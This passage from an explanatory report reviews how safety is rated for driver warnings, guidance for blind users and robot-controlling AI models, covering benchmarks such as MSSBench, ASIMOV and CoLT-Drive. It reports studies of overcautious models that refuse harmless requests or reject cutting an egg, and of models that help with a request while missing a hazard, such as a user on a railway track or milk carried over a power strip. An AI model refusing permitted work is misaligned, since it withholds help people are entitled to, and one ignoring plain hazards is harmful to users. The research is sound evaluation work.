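The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 16. One group had no warning system, and another had an accurate system that sounded only for the five dangerous events. A third group also heard an alarm at each of the 12 harmless events. The fourth also heard 12 extra alarms, but 100 metres before or after a harmless event, so they seemed to have no cause. Half of each group also had to search for phrases on a touchscreen while driving.

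The drivers treated the two imperfect systems very differently, although both were right in 5 of 17 alarms (29%). A score based on correct and incorrect alarms would rate them equally.

| | Accurate system | With unnecessary alarms | With false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms for a real danger | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Drivers braked after an unneeded alarm | – | 82% | 35% |
| Average drop in speed after an unneeded alarm | – | 3.35 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
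| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Part of the difference in braking comes from the traffic, because a driver who sees a lorry drift across may brake without any alarm. But drivers who heard the unnecessary alarms braked more often than drivers who met the same events without a warning.

The alarms also affected what drivers did in real danger. In the four dangerous events that developed slowly enough to watch, drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers used to false alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. In the fifth event, where a parked car suddenly pulled out, the groups did not differ significantly. Collisions were rare and occurred about equally often in every group.

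Lees and Lee conclude that designers should try harder to eliminate false alarms than unnecessary ones. They reason that a driver who can see what triggered an alarm learns how the system works, even if that alarm was not useful. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about months of ordinary driving. Drivers heard 17 alarms in roughly 16 miles, or about one a mile, while a field trial that Lees and Lee cite recorded one per 100 miles. They acknowledge that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying, and that their study was too small to detect anything but large effects.

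It is also unclear whether the drivers thought the alarms were unnecessary. The researchers decided which events were harmless, and the drivers rated their trust in the whole system, not the need for each alarm. Since the drivers braked after 82% of these alarms, some may have thought the warning was justified. The researchers had also told them that the system detected potential threats. If the drivers had expected warnings only of imminent crashes, they might have seen the same alarms as mistakes.

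Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of help because people can rely too much on an accurate system. In the slower dangerous events, undistracted drivers with the accurate system released the accelerator later than undistracted drivers who were used to unnecessary alarms, possibly because they were waiting for the alarm. In another simulator study, *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, 43 people drove while doing a second task. They left more room after alarms from a less reliable system, but the more reliable versions led them to over-rely on the warnings and follow more closely.

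### Why drivers switch warnings off

Drivers express their own judgment of a system when they turn it off. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States. Its researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for servicing. Lane departure systems were on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier.

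Whether drivers leave a warning system on seems to depend heavily on how it alerts them. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles, but audible ones were on in only 14%. The two systems may have detected speeding equally well, so the gap probably reflects annoyance more than accuracy. Lane systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were also more likely to be on than those that used sounds.

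Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, report that one in five Australian motorists whose cars have driver-assistance features has switched at least one off. A CarExpert article, *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*, reports that 34% of British drivers and 16% of Australian drivers admitted turning off automatic emergency braking. By contrast, the American study found front crash prevention turned on in 96% of vehicles. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because drivers who turned a feature off may have turned it on again, and many newer American cars don't let drivers disable it.

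A switch setting is therefore a poor measure of whether the alarms were appropriate. IIHS attributes part of the rise in the use of lane systems to carmakers moving the control from a button to a menu, which makes the systems harder to turn off. A driver may leave an irritating system on because the menu is confusing, or turn off a good one because of a single bad alarm. None of these figures separates false alarms from unnecessary ones. A developer would need to ask drivers about individual alarms soon after they sounded and compare the answers with the sensor records.

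### What blind participants wanted to hear

A blind person can't check a spoken direction by looking, and most of the people who rate such directions for AI developers can see. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind or low-vision people to rate models' answers to requests such as how to enter a particular shop. The models based their answers on photographs of streets and rooms. The participants rated how afraid an answer would make them, whether they could act on it, whether it gave enough information, whether it was concise, and its overall quality.

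The answers generally caused little fear and described actions that participants could take. Most complaints were about how the answers presented information. Participants wanted a short overview followed by details, with specific directions and distances in metres or steps. They disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians, which one of the models often added. Such a warning resembles an unnecessary alarm because it is reasonable on almost any street but doesn't tell the listener where the car is or which way to move.

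In a second round, four participants, two of them new, used screen readers to compare answers online. They strongly preferred answers in the format the first group had asked for. They also preferred answers that a person had corrected, although they didn't know which ones those were. They disagreed about whether extra detail was worth the extra length.

Six people are enough to show a problem with generic warnings, but too few to show what blind pedestrians in general want. Five of the six were men, all were between 48 and 55, and none listed a guide dog among their usual aids. Someone who has recently lost their sight might find the same directions much more frightening.

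### Sighted people in their place

Kim and colleagues used 25 sighted annotators to build a larger dataset, VL-GuideData. The annotators were proxy raters, who judged on behalf of users whose situation they didn't share. Two or three annotators rated each of 2,112 answers. The researchers dropped the two measures that depended most on a blind person's experience and instead used ones that a sighted person could check in the photograph.

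| Blind and low-vision participants rated | Sighted annotators rated |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety, and whether the answer contained hallucinations |
| Actionability | Accuracy of directions, and accuracy of distances |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

Kim and colleagues made the change because collecting preferences from blind people as they walk could endanger them, and recruiting enough of them for thousands of ratings would be difficult. The researchers also recognised that sighted people can't authentically report a blind person's experience, so they didn't ask the annotators to guess how afraid someone would be. That was better than collecting invented fear ratings, but it left fear out of the larger dataset.

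The safety ratings can't replace fear ratings, because accurate directions across 15 steps of open road, with no kerb or wall to follow, might be safe but still frighten a person into staying at home. The researchers thought they could do without fear ratings partly because the first answers had caused little fear. But the models wrote new answers in a different format for the sighted annotators, so the earlier ratings don't show how frightening the new answers would be.

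The substitution also weakened one of the blind participants' clearest complaints, that routine cautions, such as watching out for cars when crossing, were unhelpful. An answer with such a caution could still get a 4 on the annotators' five-point safety scale. Annotators could also mark it down for conciseness, but neither rating would show that blind listeners had this complaint.

Sighted raters can see when an answer is wrong, which is a big advantage. A blind participant who hears that a shop is at two o'clock, ten steps away, can't check this against a photograph. The annotators found frequent errors in direction and distance, and nearly 1,000 answers failed the hallucination check, which also covered repetition and steps in the wrong order. A confident but wrong answer may cause little fear because the listener doesn't know it is wrong. Sighted people are therefore better at judging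 whether directions match a photograph, while blind people are better at judging whether they could follow the directions and would feel safe doing so.

### How closely do proxies match users?

The clearest test would be to have blind and sighted people rate the same answers. Kim and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but some of their other results give indirect evidence.

Before collecting ratings, the researchers had 24 sighted annotators decide whether a blind person would be likely to make each request. Two annotators judged each request and agreed 62% of the time. Annotators typically accepted 60% to 80% of requests. If both accepted 70%, they would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.1. The annotators therefore seem to have shared little idea of what a blind person would ask. The blind and low-vision participants later checked the quality of the requests,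 which partly makes up for this.

The two groups may also have meant different things by a good answer. Among sighted annotators, sufficiency (whether the answer gave enough information) had a correlation of 0.85 with overall quality. In a separate set of correlations, the figures are only 0.33 for sufficiency and 0.31 for whether the answer was hard to act on. Only blind and low-vision participants rated how hard answers were to act on, so both figures are presumably theirs. If so, sufficiency mattered much less to them than the sighted annotators' ratings suggest.

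The questionnaire probably explains some of that gap. In the sample screen that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the overall rating question asks whether the answer provides "all the necessary information", which is almost the same as the question about sufficiency. Annotators would likely give similar answers to both.

Automatic measures that predict sighted people's judgements can fail badly with blind users. CLIP-S, a common measure of how well a caption fits an image, had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings on one general set of captions, but −0.02 with the blind and low-vision participants' ratings. Part of the drop must come from the task, because CLIP-S suits short captions and these were long instructions. Even so, a developer can't assume that a score that works for captions will work for guidance.

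Kim and colleagues built their own evaluator, VL-Guide-S, which scores answers on all seven of the sighted annotators' measures. It matched those annotators better than an existing multi-measure evaluator did. But its training scores for guidance came from an AI model, GPT-4o mini, which followed criteria like those given to the annotators. The evaluator therefore learned from a model's imitation of sighted people, who were themselves standing in for blind people. An early, smaller version had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the blind and low-vision participants' ratings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even the larger version performs only modestly on this kind of guidance.

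In *Walk Well*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used sighted people as proxies. The participants worked in pairs, one wearing an eye mask and the other walking behind and giving directions. From these walks, the researchers identified six kinds of useful reminder, such as obstacles, junctions and oncoming people. They then surveyed 34 visually impaired people, of whom 30 (88%) had a positive or fairly positive view of the categories.

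This is reassuring about the broad categories, but people can approve of a list that omits something they need. A sighted person in an eye mask also has no practice using a cane or judging traffic by ear, so they probably need more reminders than an experienced blind walker. That may be why some of the less enthusiastic respondents thought the reminders could be redundant. Others worried that the model would give inaccurate reminders.

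### One path, two different answers

The right directions also depend on the user. Suppose a tree branch hangs across a smooth, wide path at head height. A wheelchair user can pass underneath, but a blind pedestrian could walk into it because a cane sweeping the ground would miss it. A low barrier across the same path would stop the wheelchair user, but the blind pedestrian might get past it at some risk.

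Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, use both obstacles as examples in a benchmark that assesses the same surroundings for different users. They reconstructed 1,000 scenes from first-person videos and added obstacles. Annotators then labelled each route passable, passable with a detour, high-risk or blocked, separately for blind or visually impaired people, wheelchair users, humanoid robots, four-legged robots and drones. Each assessment is still a single label, but it records whom the route is for.

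The researchers tested nine AI models on 200 routes. The table shows success rates for five of them.

| Model | Blind or visually impaired | Wheelchair user | Humanoid robot | Four-legged robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 | 51.5% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 41.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.5% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.5% | 33.0% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 68.5% |
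| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.5% | 56.5% | 4.0% | 20.5% |

A model that does well for one type of user may do poorly for another. Gemini 3.6 had the best score of all nine models for blind users but did much worse than GPT-4o for wheelchair users. A developer who looked only at an average score could choose the wrong model for wheelchair users.

The columns aren't directly comparable, however. Drones and four-legged robots succeed by reaching the goal without a collision. For each of the other three users, the model writes directions that must meet every requirement for that user. Directions for a blind person have to use steps and clock directions, communicate any risk and avoid visual language. An answer that sends someone towards an obstacle fails, and a safe answer that gives the distance in metres apparently fails too, although the participants in the VL-GuideData study were happy with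 either unit.

This all-or-nothing scoring may explain an odd result from the full test of 1,931 routes. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right accessibility label for a blind user about 97% of the time, but only 43.6% of its directions succeeded.

The models also had help from their prompts, which Hu and colleagues build from a summary of each case. For a blind user, the summary includes hints about the risk and which side to pass on. For a wheelchair user, it indicates whether the route is accessible. It is worrying that the models did so poorly even with these hints, but their scores are weak evidence of whether a model could notice the branch from images alone.

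Hu and colleagues argue that their annotators didn't need personal experience of disability, because the labels follow from the size of the obstacle and the user's body. This argument is mostly convincing for a wheelchair and a narrow gap, where measurements can show whether the chair fits. It is less convincing for a blind person and a low barrier, where the risk also depends on whether the person uses a cane or a guide dog and how well they know the street. Hu and colleagues concede that people with lived experience would help decide which routes are high-risk and which are blocked. Someone who wrongly labels a difficult route as blocked could send a blind pedestrian on a long detour around a barrier they pass every day.

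## When is a single label good enough?

Many decisions have only two outcomes, and a label with two values can be enough for them. Navigation software has to send people down a street or around it, even though marking the street as blocked may be unfair to some blind pedestrians. A company installs a robot's new software or keeps the old version, and a robot hands over an object or holds on to it. A label with two values also has practical advantages over a richer record.

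A single label is easy to apply repeatedly, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a system. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes software for testing language models that control robots. Its developers needed less than two days to set up each benchmark and 3 to 8 hours to test each further model. In one test, they measured how often six recent models refused four unsafe instructions. When told to mutilate a human-shaped object, four of the six refused in most trials. A refusal means the same thing whichever model gives it, so a developer can rerun the test on each new version to see whether the model has got worse. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* similarly reports that the new model beat version 1.6 at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

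Labels are also easier to audit than scores. An auditor can watch a recording and see whether a robot hit anyone, but would struggle to say whether its smoothness deserved 0.6 or 0.7. A yes-or-no label is enough to block a release over a collision, so a developer can promise in advance not to release any version that hits a person in testing. Like the hard penalties in driving scores, this rule stops good performance elsewhere from making up for a collision.

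However, such a label is a much better reason to stop than to go ahead. One strike proves that the robot can hit people, but a clean record does not rule out a serious fault. A robot that hits someone in 1% of trials still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without hitting anyone (0.99³⁰⁰).

### One request in two scenes

The main complaint against single labels is that they leave out the circumstances. One response is to include them in the question. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs requests with a safe and an unsafe picture. Someone who asks how to practise running should get advice if the picture shows a clean walkway, but a warning if it shows the edge of a cliff.

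Their benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,200 cases for a chat assistant and 760 for a household robot, half of them safe. For the chat cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o ordinary photographs. The model suggested an activity that would be safe in each scene, such as swinging a baseball bat on a field, and a place where the same activity would be unsafe, such as a shop. They then found matching pictures on the web. For the robot, they wrote the tasks by hand, including turning on a microwave with a knife inside, and took most of the pictures from a simulator.

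A model was right if it helped in the safe scene and warned or refused in the unsafe one. These are the results for the three commercial models:

| Model | Chat, safe | Chat, unsafe | Robot, safe | Robot, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 43.5% | 98.4% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 34.3% | 98.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 19.8% | 99.7% | 3.9% |

A model that always helped would get 100% on the safe cases and 0% on the unsafe ones. All three models came close to that as robot controllers. This is obvious from the labels because Zhou and colleagues reported the safe and unsafe cases separately. When they told models to judge safety explicitly, the models caught more dangers but also raised more false alarms in safe scenes.

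Much of the trouble with the robot tasks came from missing the relevant part of the scene. GPT-4o scored 69.0% with a two-step method designed for these tasks. Its score rose to 82.2% when the researchers told it which part of the scene mattered, and to 87.1% when they told it what was in that part.

### What newer models get right

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) tested seven newer commercial models on the chat cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 94.3% on safe scenes and 82.5% on unsafe ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 84.8% and 63.5%. This is a large improvement on 2024, but the task may have been easier, which could explain part of it. The newer models only had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", whereas Zhou and colleagues had judged whether a model's ordinary answer contained a warning.

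At least some models can label a scene unsafe when asked, yet fail to warn about the danger when helping a user. Barrios and Barrios gave two small open models 150 pairs of scenes, each pair with a safe and an unsafe version, and made requests that didn't mention safety. One model warned about some risk in 55% of unsafe scenes and 45% of safe ones. The other warned in about a quarter of each. In one unsafe scene, a user standing on a railway track asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. Both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track, although one had correctly labelled the scene unsafe when asked for a label.

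In the chat cases, the unsafe pictures also tend to be larger, because they came from the web while the safe ones came from an existing photo collection. A rule that labels every picture over 640 pixels unsafe, whatever it shows, scores 82.3%, and only Opus 5.5 clearly beat it. The models probably weren't relying on size, since the five that Barrios and Barrios could check did no worse on pictures where the rule fails. On 88 pairs chosen so that size didn't reveal the label, Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% and the rule 50%.

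The robot cases have a different weakness. In 230 of the 380 pairs, the instruction changes along with the picture, so a model might get the label from the words alone. On the other 150 pairs, fourteen open models did little better than guessing. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) addresses this by combining each of two pictures with each of two requests and specifying which of the four combinations should change the answer.

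Those fourteen models were small, but much larger ones make similar mistakes when they control a robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models in that role. In its examples, Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carries a cup of milk over a power strip.

### From hospital records to robot instructions

The people who built MSSBench labelled it themselves. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks rely more on outside judgement. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) began with harmless pictures from robots' cameras and had AI models add a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot. A model then wrote instructions for the scene, including one to "ignore the child" and carry on crushing rubbish. Other scenarios came from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments.

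People voted on whether each instruction was undesirable, and the winning answer became the label. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective. They don't report in the main text how many people voted on each item or how closely the voters agreed, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from a unanimous vote. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 83.6% of the time across the benchmark and about 90% on the injury scenarios.

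The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, divides the judgement into several labels. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Raters chose the most likely injury, its severity, the effect of telling the grandmother, and the severity after she was told. Each answer is still a single label, but it covers only one question.

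The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures paired with a limit on the robot, such as the weight it can lift. The best models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% on naming the likely injury from text. They were worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74% for identifying an action's effect on the risk. With the pictures, even the best model pointed to an object that broke the robot's limits in 38.6% of cases.

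### Clear hazards or careful filtering?

Five people rated each written scenario and each video in ASIMOV-2.0. Jindal and colleagues then removed scenarios with low consensus, which they attributed to ambiguity. They kept videos with at least 60% agreement, and pictures where at least 80% of raters agreed that a forbidden object was present. The published dataset sizes count only the items that remained, so they don't show how often raters disagreed.

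The 60% threshold is weaker than it sounds. When five people answer yes or no, at least three always agree, so the threshold removes nothing. On a question with four options, such as the type of injury, five people choosing at random would still meet it about 41% of the time. We therefore can't assume high agreement on these items.

The 80% threshold is stricter, but with few raters it still lets some contested items through. If the public were evenly split on whether an object broke the rule, at least four out of five raters would say it did about 19% of the time. The labels that pass the threshold therefore include both clear hazards and some contested items that passed by chance.

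This also makes it hard to compare models with people. If four of five raters typically agreed about an action's effect, one rater chosen at random would match the label 80% of the time, and the best model's 74% would be close to human performance. On videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average. Jindal and colleagues kept only videos where the standard deviation of the raters' times was below one second. In videos near that limit, a typical rater would also be 0.7 or 0.8 seconds from the raters' average.

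The benchmarks leave out more than disputed items. Emergency records omit people whom a machine frightened, crowded or delayed but didn't injure. Only six of the 319 written scenarios have "no injury" as the likely severity, so the written scenarios barely test for needless alarm, although 193 of the videos show no realistic injury. A choice between safe and unsafe also gives a robot no option to ask. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) treats asking the user or looking again as a valid decision when the evidence is insufficient, and Google is introducing a benchmark that covers asking humans for clarification.

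### Four conditions for using one label

A single label is enough when all cases that share it deserve the same response. Cases with the same label can deserve different responses because of the situation, the kind of fault, who objects, or the decision that follows. Each of these four gives a condition that must hold for a single label to be enough.

A single label is good enough only if the context is fixed and visible to whoever assigns it. A picture often provides that context, but not always. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds conversations around MSSBench's pictures. In two conversations about the same picture, the user asks which part of a cliff might give way. The question is sensible from a hiker planning a safe route, but alarming from someone who has just asked where to push a person off. The 15 models tested tended either to miss danger that emerged gradually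 or to refuse harmless requests.

For a single label to be good enough, only one dimension should be at stake. MSSBench uses "unsafe" for injury, property damage, illegality and offence. When Barrios and Barrios showed 20 of the "offensive" situations to a person who didn't know the labels, that person saw danger in only four. This check was tiny, but it suggests that a developer who wants to prevent injuries shouldn't rely on the combined label.

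The people affected should also largely agree, whatever the raters think. In a demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model classified an egg as a living thing and therefore rejected cutting it. The researchers declined to call this an error because people disagree about it.

Finally, the decision has to be known, because it determines where the line between safe and unsafe should fall. Stopping is worthwhile when

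$$\text{probability of harm} > \frac{\text{cost of stopping}}{\text{cost of harm}}$$

Suppose a burn is a loss of 1,000 units, pausing a robot is a loss of 1, and withdrawing it from service is a loss of 100. The robot should pause if the chance of a burn is above 0.1% and be withdrawn if the chance is above 10%. At 2%, the situation is unsafe enough for a pause but not for a withdrawal, so one label can't serve both decisions.

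A badly placed threshold can also discard useful information in a score. One of the small models that Barrios and Barrios tested gave the more dangerous scene the higher risk score in 88% of pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. It scored the person on the railway track at 27% and the view from above the tracks at 8.5%, and labelled both safe because the threshold was 50%. A threshold between those two scores would have separated the scenes, even though the scores aren't true probabilities of harm.

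### A collision, a hot pan and a queue

| | Robot strikes a pedestrian | Robot hands a hot pan to a small child | Robot edges through a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context fixed and visible | Yes, if the contact is on record | Only if the age and temperature are known | Rarely |
| One dimension | Harmful contact | Burns | Contact, fear, rudeness and delay |
| Affected people agree | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Probably not |
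| Known decision | Block the release | Keep hold of the pan | Unclear |

The collision meets all four conditions if the developer defines a strike beforehand. The definition is needed because a care robot has to touch people, and a pedestrian can walk into a parked robot. A limit on contact force, with a rule for who was moving, settles most of these cases. The label is then enough to justify holding back the software, but not to determine whether the robot was going too fast or what the developer should fix. As in Santa Monica, those questions require a separate judgement about what happened before the contact.

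The pan needs more care because a camera can't measure its temperature. The robot has to infer heat from steam or a lit hob, and the right answer changes if the pan has cooled or the child is a fifteen-year-old wearing oven gloves. If the child is four and the pan is straight off the heat, the label "unsafe" is enough to rule out handing it over. The label doesn't cover what the robot does instead, and leaving the pan on the edge of a low table could be just as dangerous.

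The queue example meets none of the conditions for using a single label. Edging through may be fine if the robot is carrying a defibrillator and people have room to step back, but not if it is returning to its charger and someone in the queue is on crutches. People may also object for different reasons, such as rudeness or fear of being knocked over. Even if everyone called the action inappropriate, the developer wouldn't know whether to make the robot wait, ask people to move or take another route. A yes-or-no record of whether the robot touched anyone is still worth keeping, but the rest of the judgement needs separate ratings and a set of acceptable actions.

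## How should people be asked to assess a system's behaviour?

A developer who wants to know whether people think a robot should edge through a queue needs to ask more than one question, and the answers depend partly on how the developer asks. The same applies to driverless cars. Suppose one is on a narrow residential street in the rain, with parked cars along its side and a cyclist coming the other way. The car slows from 20 to 15 mph and passes the cyclist with 0.7 metres to spare. Nobody is hurt, but the developer has to decide whether the software may keep passing cyclists like this on wet, narrow streets.

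This section uses this example throughout, from recording the conditions to making the decision. The street, the car and its ratings are fictional.

The developer sets three rules before anyone sees the recording. If trained reviewers confirm that the pass put someone in actual danger, the developer withholds the whole software version. If at least a quarter of cyclists or a quarter of drivers call the pass dangerous or potentially dangerous, the software may no longer pass in this way. If more than a quarter of either group can't tell, the developer collects better evidence. The threshold of a quarter is a choice about how many objections matter, and no statistical method can show that it is right. Setting it in advance stops the developer from picking a threshold that suits the result.

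### Recording the conditions

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) recommend describing the context well enough for other researchers to tell whether a result applies to their own case. This context includes local culture, the abilities of the people present, the shape and use of the space, the robot's task, and whether people are alone or in a group. They note that a robot might drive more slowly in a nursery than in an office with the same layout.

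For the car and the cyclist, the record could look like this:

| Condition | Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 m between the parked cars and the far kerb; car 2 m wide | Leaves little room for error |
| Surface | Wet, with puddles | Braking from 15 mph takes about 6.4 m, against 3.2 m in the dry |
| Visibility | Dusk, light rain, both with lights on | The car could see the cyclist from 60 m away |
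| Speed | Car 15 mph, cyclist 10 mph | They approach each other at 25 mph |
| Priority | The parked cars are on the car's side | The car should be ready to wait |
| Purpose | Empty car returning to its depot | Waiting would delay no passenger |
| People | One adult cyclist | A cyclist may swerve to avoid a puddle |

The braking distances assume a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and half that on a wet one. Every rater should get the same short description, because someone who assumes the road is dry is judging a different pass. The developer can also show the same recording to another group and describe the road as dry, to measure how much the rain affects people's judgements.

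### Which view to show

Viewpoint can change people's ratings of a system even when its behaviour stays the same. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues tested this in *Point of View* (2026) with 24 people in virtual reality. A simulated robot drove through two groups of walkers, and participants watched from overhead, from the position of the walker nearest the robot's path, or from the position of a walker farther away. The robot came within 0.95 metres of the near walker and 2.53 metres of the far one. After each pass, participants rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed on seven-point scales.

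Averaged over the three versions of the robot's behaviour, the disturbance rating was 2.74 from the near position and 2.26 from overhead, a statistically significant difference. The sociability rating was slightly lower from the near position (3.71 compared with 3.96), but that difference could easily be due to chance. An overhead video may therefore be adequate for judging sociability but misleading for judging disturbance.

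The view also affects which details people notice. In one version, the robot slowed down and nodded at the participant. This raised its sociability rating from 3.50 to 4.48 when people watched from the near position. When they watched from overhead, the rating was 3.99 with or without the nod, presumably because a nod is hard to see from above.

The effect on disturbance was only about half a point, and all the averages were in the lower half of the scale. Agrawal and colleagues note that a real robot's noise and physical presence might produce stronger reactions. Nobody in the study was on a bicycle, so the size of the effect may be different on the street. But the result is a good reason not to rely on overhead video alone, which is what Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues did when they collected ratings for SocNavData2026.

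In the cyclist assessment, raters therefore see two synchronised views. The car's front camera shows what information the software could have had, and a reconstruction from the cyclist's position shows how close and fast the car seemed. Both views display the car's speed.

The recording pauses 25 metres before the two meet, and raters answer the first question without knowing what the car did or how the encounter ended. This reduces hindsight bias and prevents the car's choice from influencing their view of what would have been acceptable.

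### What each format can reveal

The developer could ask for a rating, a choice between two recordings, a list of acceptable actions, or a yes-or-no answer. These formats give different information and require different amounts of work.

| Format | Reveals | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | How good or bad people find an action, and how widely they differ | The reason for a low rating; people also use scales differently | One answer per question |
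| Choice between two recordings | Small differences in quality | Whether either action is acceptable | 15 choices to compare six actions with each other |
| Acceptable set | Whether several actions would do | Which acceptable action is best, and any action missing from the list | One decision per action, plus the work of writing the list |
| Yes, no or can't tell | Whether an action crosses a line, and whether the evidence is good enough | How far it crosses the line | Only a few seconds in FluidTest |

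Asking raters to choose between two recordings would be a poor way to make this decision, because they might reliably prefer 15 mph to 20 mph even if they thought both were reckless. Agrawal and colleagues avoided comparisons for this reason. Comparisons would be more useful later, if the developer had two acceptable ways of passing and wanted to know which one cyclists preferred.

None of the formats shows when the danger arose, so the developer would need to ask raters to mark that moment or rate continuously. The cyclist assessment combines an acceptable set with short ratings, and raters can answer "can't tell" to any question.

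### CoLT-Drive and sets of acceptable actions

*CoLT-Drive* (2026), from researchers at Nvidia, is the best example of acceptable sets in driving. It tests whether AI models respond sensibly to unusual objects in the road. Its 3,536 images are based on 29 street scenes. The researchers used an image-editing model to add one of 50 kinds of object, such as a dog, a pothole or a cyclist, usually 15 to 35 metres ahead. They also made a second version of each image without the surrounding vehicles.

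The AI model being tested chooses one of five speed actions, such as slowing down or stopping, and one of five steering actions, such as keeping to the lane or moving slightly left. The answer is correct if the pair is in the image's set of acceptable pairs. For example, the car should move right if a dog is on the left of the lane, but may move either way if the dog is in the middle.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable pair 83% of the time in scenes with unusual hazards, but scored 40% on a separate set of ordinary driving scenes. It would be strange if the model were twice as good with unusual hazards as with everyday traffic. The gap probably arises partly because each ordinary scene has only one pair marked correct, so a reasonable alternative counts as an error.

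Three reviewers used a shared guide to independently label the 1,768 images that still had traffic. They chose identical sets of actions for 78.5% of these images. This is a strict test, because one extra action in one reviewer's set counts as a disagreement. The reviewers then discussed the other 380 images and decided on each action separately, considering the object's position, the available space and the traffic. They didn't accept every action that any reviewer had listed, which could have let in mistakes, or keep only those that all three had listed, which could have removed good options.

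For the images without traffic, the team started from the agreed sets and added actions that the extra space made safe, so the agreement figures cover only half the benchmark.

The sets are also small. In four of the five object categories, the median image has only one acceptable pair, so many images effectively have a single label. A single label may be right for an image of a fallen tree, but an image of a street where a car can either wait or creep past needs more than one acceptable pair.

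### Measuring agreement between sets

Ordinary kappa would treat two sets that share most of their actions as completely different labels. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, describes a measure that gives credit for overlap:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions in both sets}}{\text{actions in either set}} \times m$$

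The factor *m* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose one reviewer thinks the car could wait for the cyclist or pass at walking pace. The table shows how far other reviewers' sets are from the first reviewer's.

| Other reviewer's set | Shared actions | *m* | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
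| Wait, walking pace | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, walking pace, carry on at 20 mph | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| Wait | 1 of 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Wait, pass at 15 mph | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| Pass at 15 mph | 0 of 3 | 0 | 1 |

Krippendorff's alpha compares the average distance between reviewers of the same image with the distance expected if labels had no connection to the images:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed distance}}{\text{expected distance}}$$

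For example, an observed distance of 0.14 and an expected distance of 0.80 would give an alpha of 0.825. Nvidia's researchers report this value for CoLT-Drive but don't give the two distances.

An alpha of 0.825 is high, but it slightly overstates how well the reviewers agreed. It is higher than the alpha for any of the five categories, which range from 0.692 for road hazards to 0.817 for people and animals, probably because combining the categories increases the distance expected by chance. Reviewers can beat chance on the combined images just by recognising that a fallen tree requires braking and a shadow doesn't. The category figures are better evidence of whether they agree about what to do around a particular kind of object. Road hazards such as potholes were the hardest. Reviewers chose different sets for 35.6% of these images because it was often unclear whether to stay in the lane,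 steer around the hazard or stop.

The distance measure also does not account for how dangerous an action is. In the table, a reviewer who adds "carry on at 20 mph" is closer to the original set than one who leaves out "pass at walking pace", although adding a dangerous action is a much worse mistake. A developer should therefore report separately how often reviewers disagreed about dangerous actions. Passonneau argues more generally that the amount of agreement required depends on what the labels are for.

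### What a still image leaves out

The CoLT-Drive reviewers judged still images, with a record of the car's own recent motion. This is probably enough to judge how the car should respond to a fallen tree. But a still image can't show whether an approaching cyclist is wobbling, speeding up or braking. The action "slow down" could also mean slowing from 20 to 15 mph or from 20 to 5, and the difference is crucial for this cyclist.

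Nvidia's researchers say they test only the immediate response, not how the encounter develops. They also excluded original scenes with bad weather, so their results are little evidence of how well people would agree about scenes on wet streets. For the cyclist assessment, raters need video and a list of actions with a speed for each.

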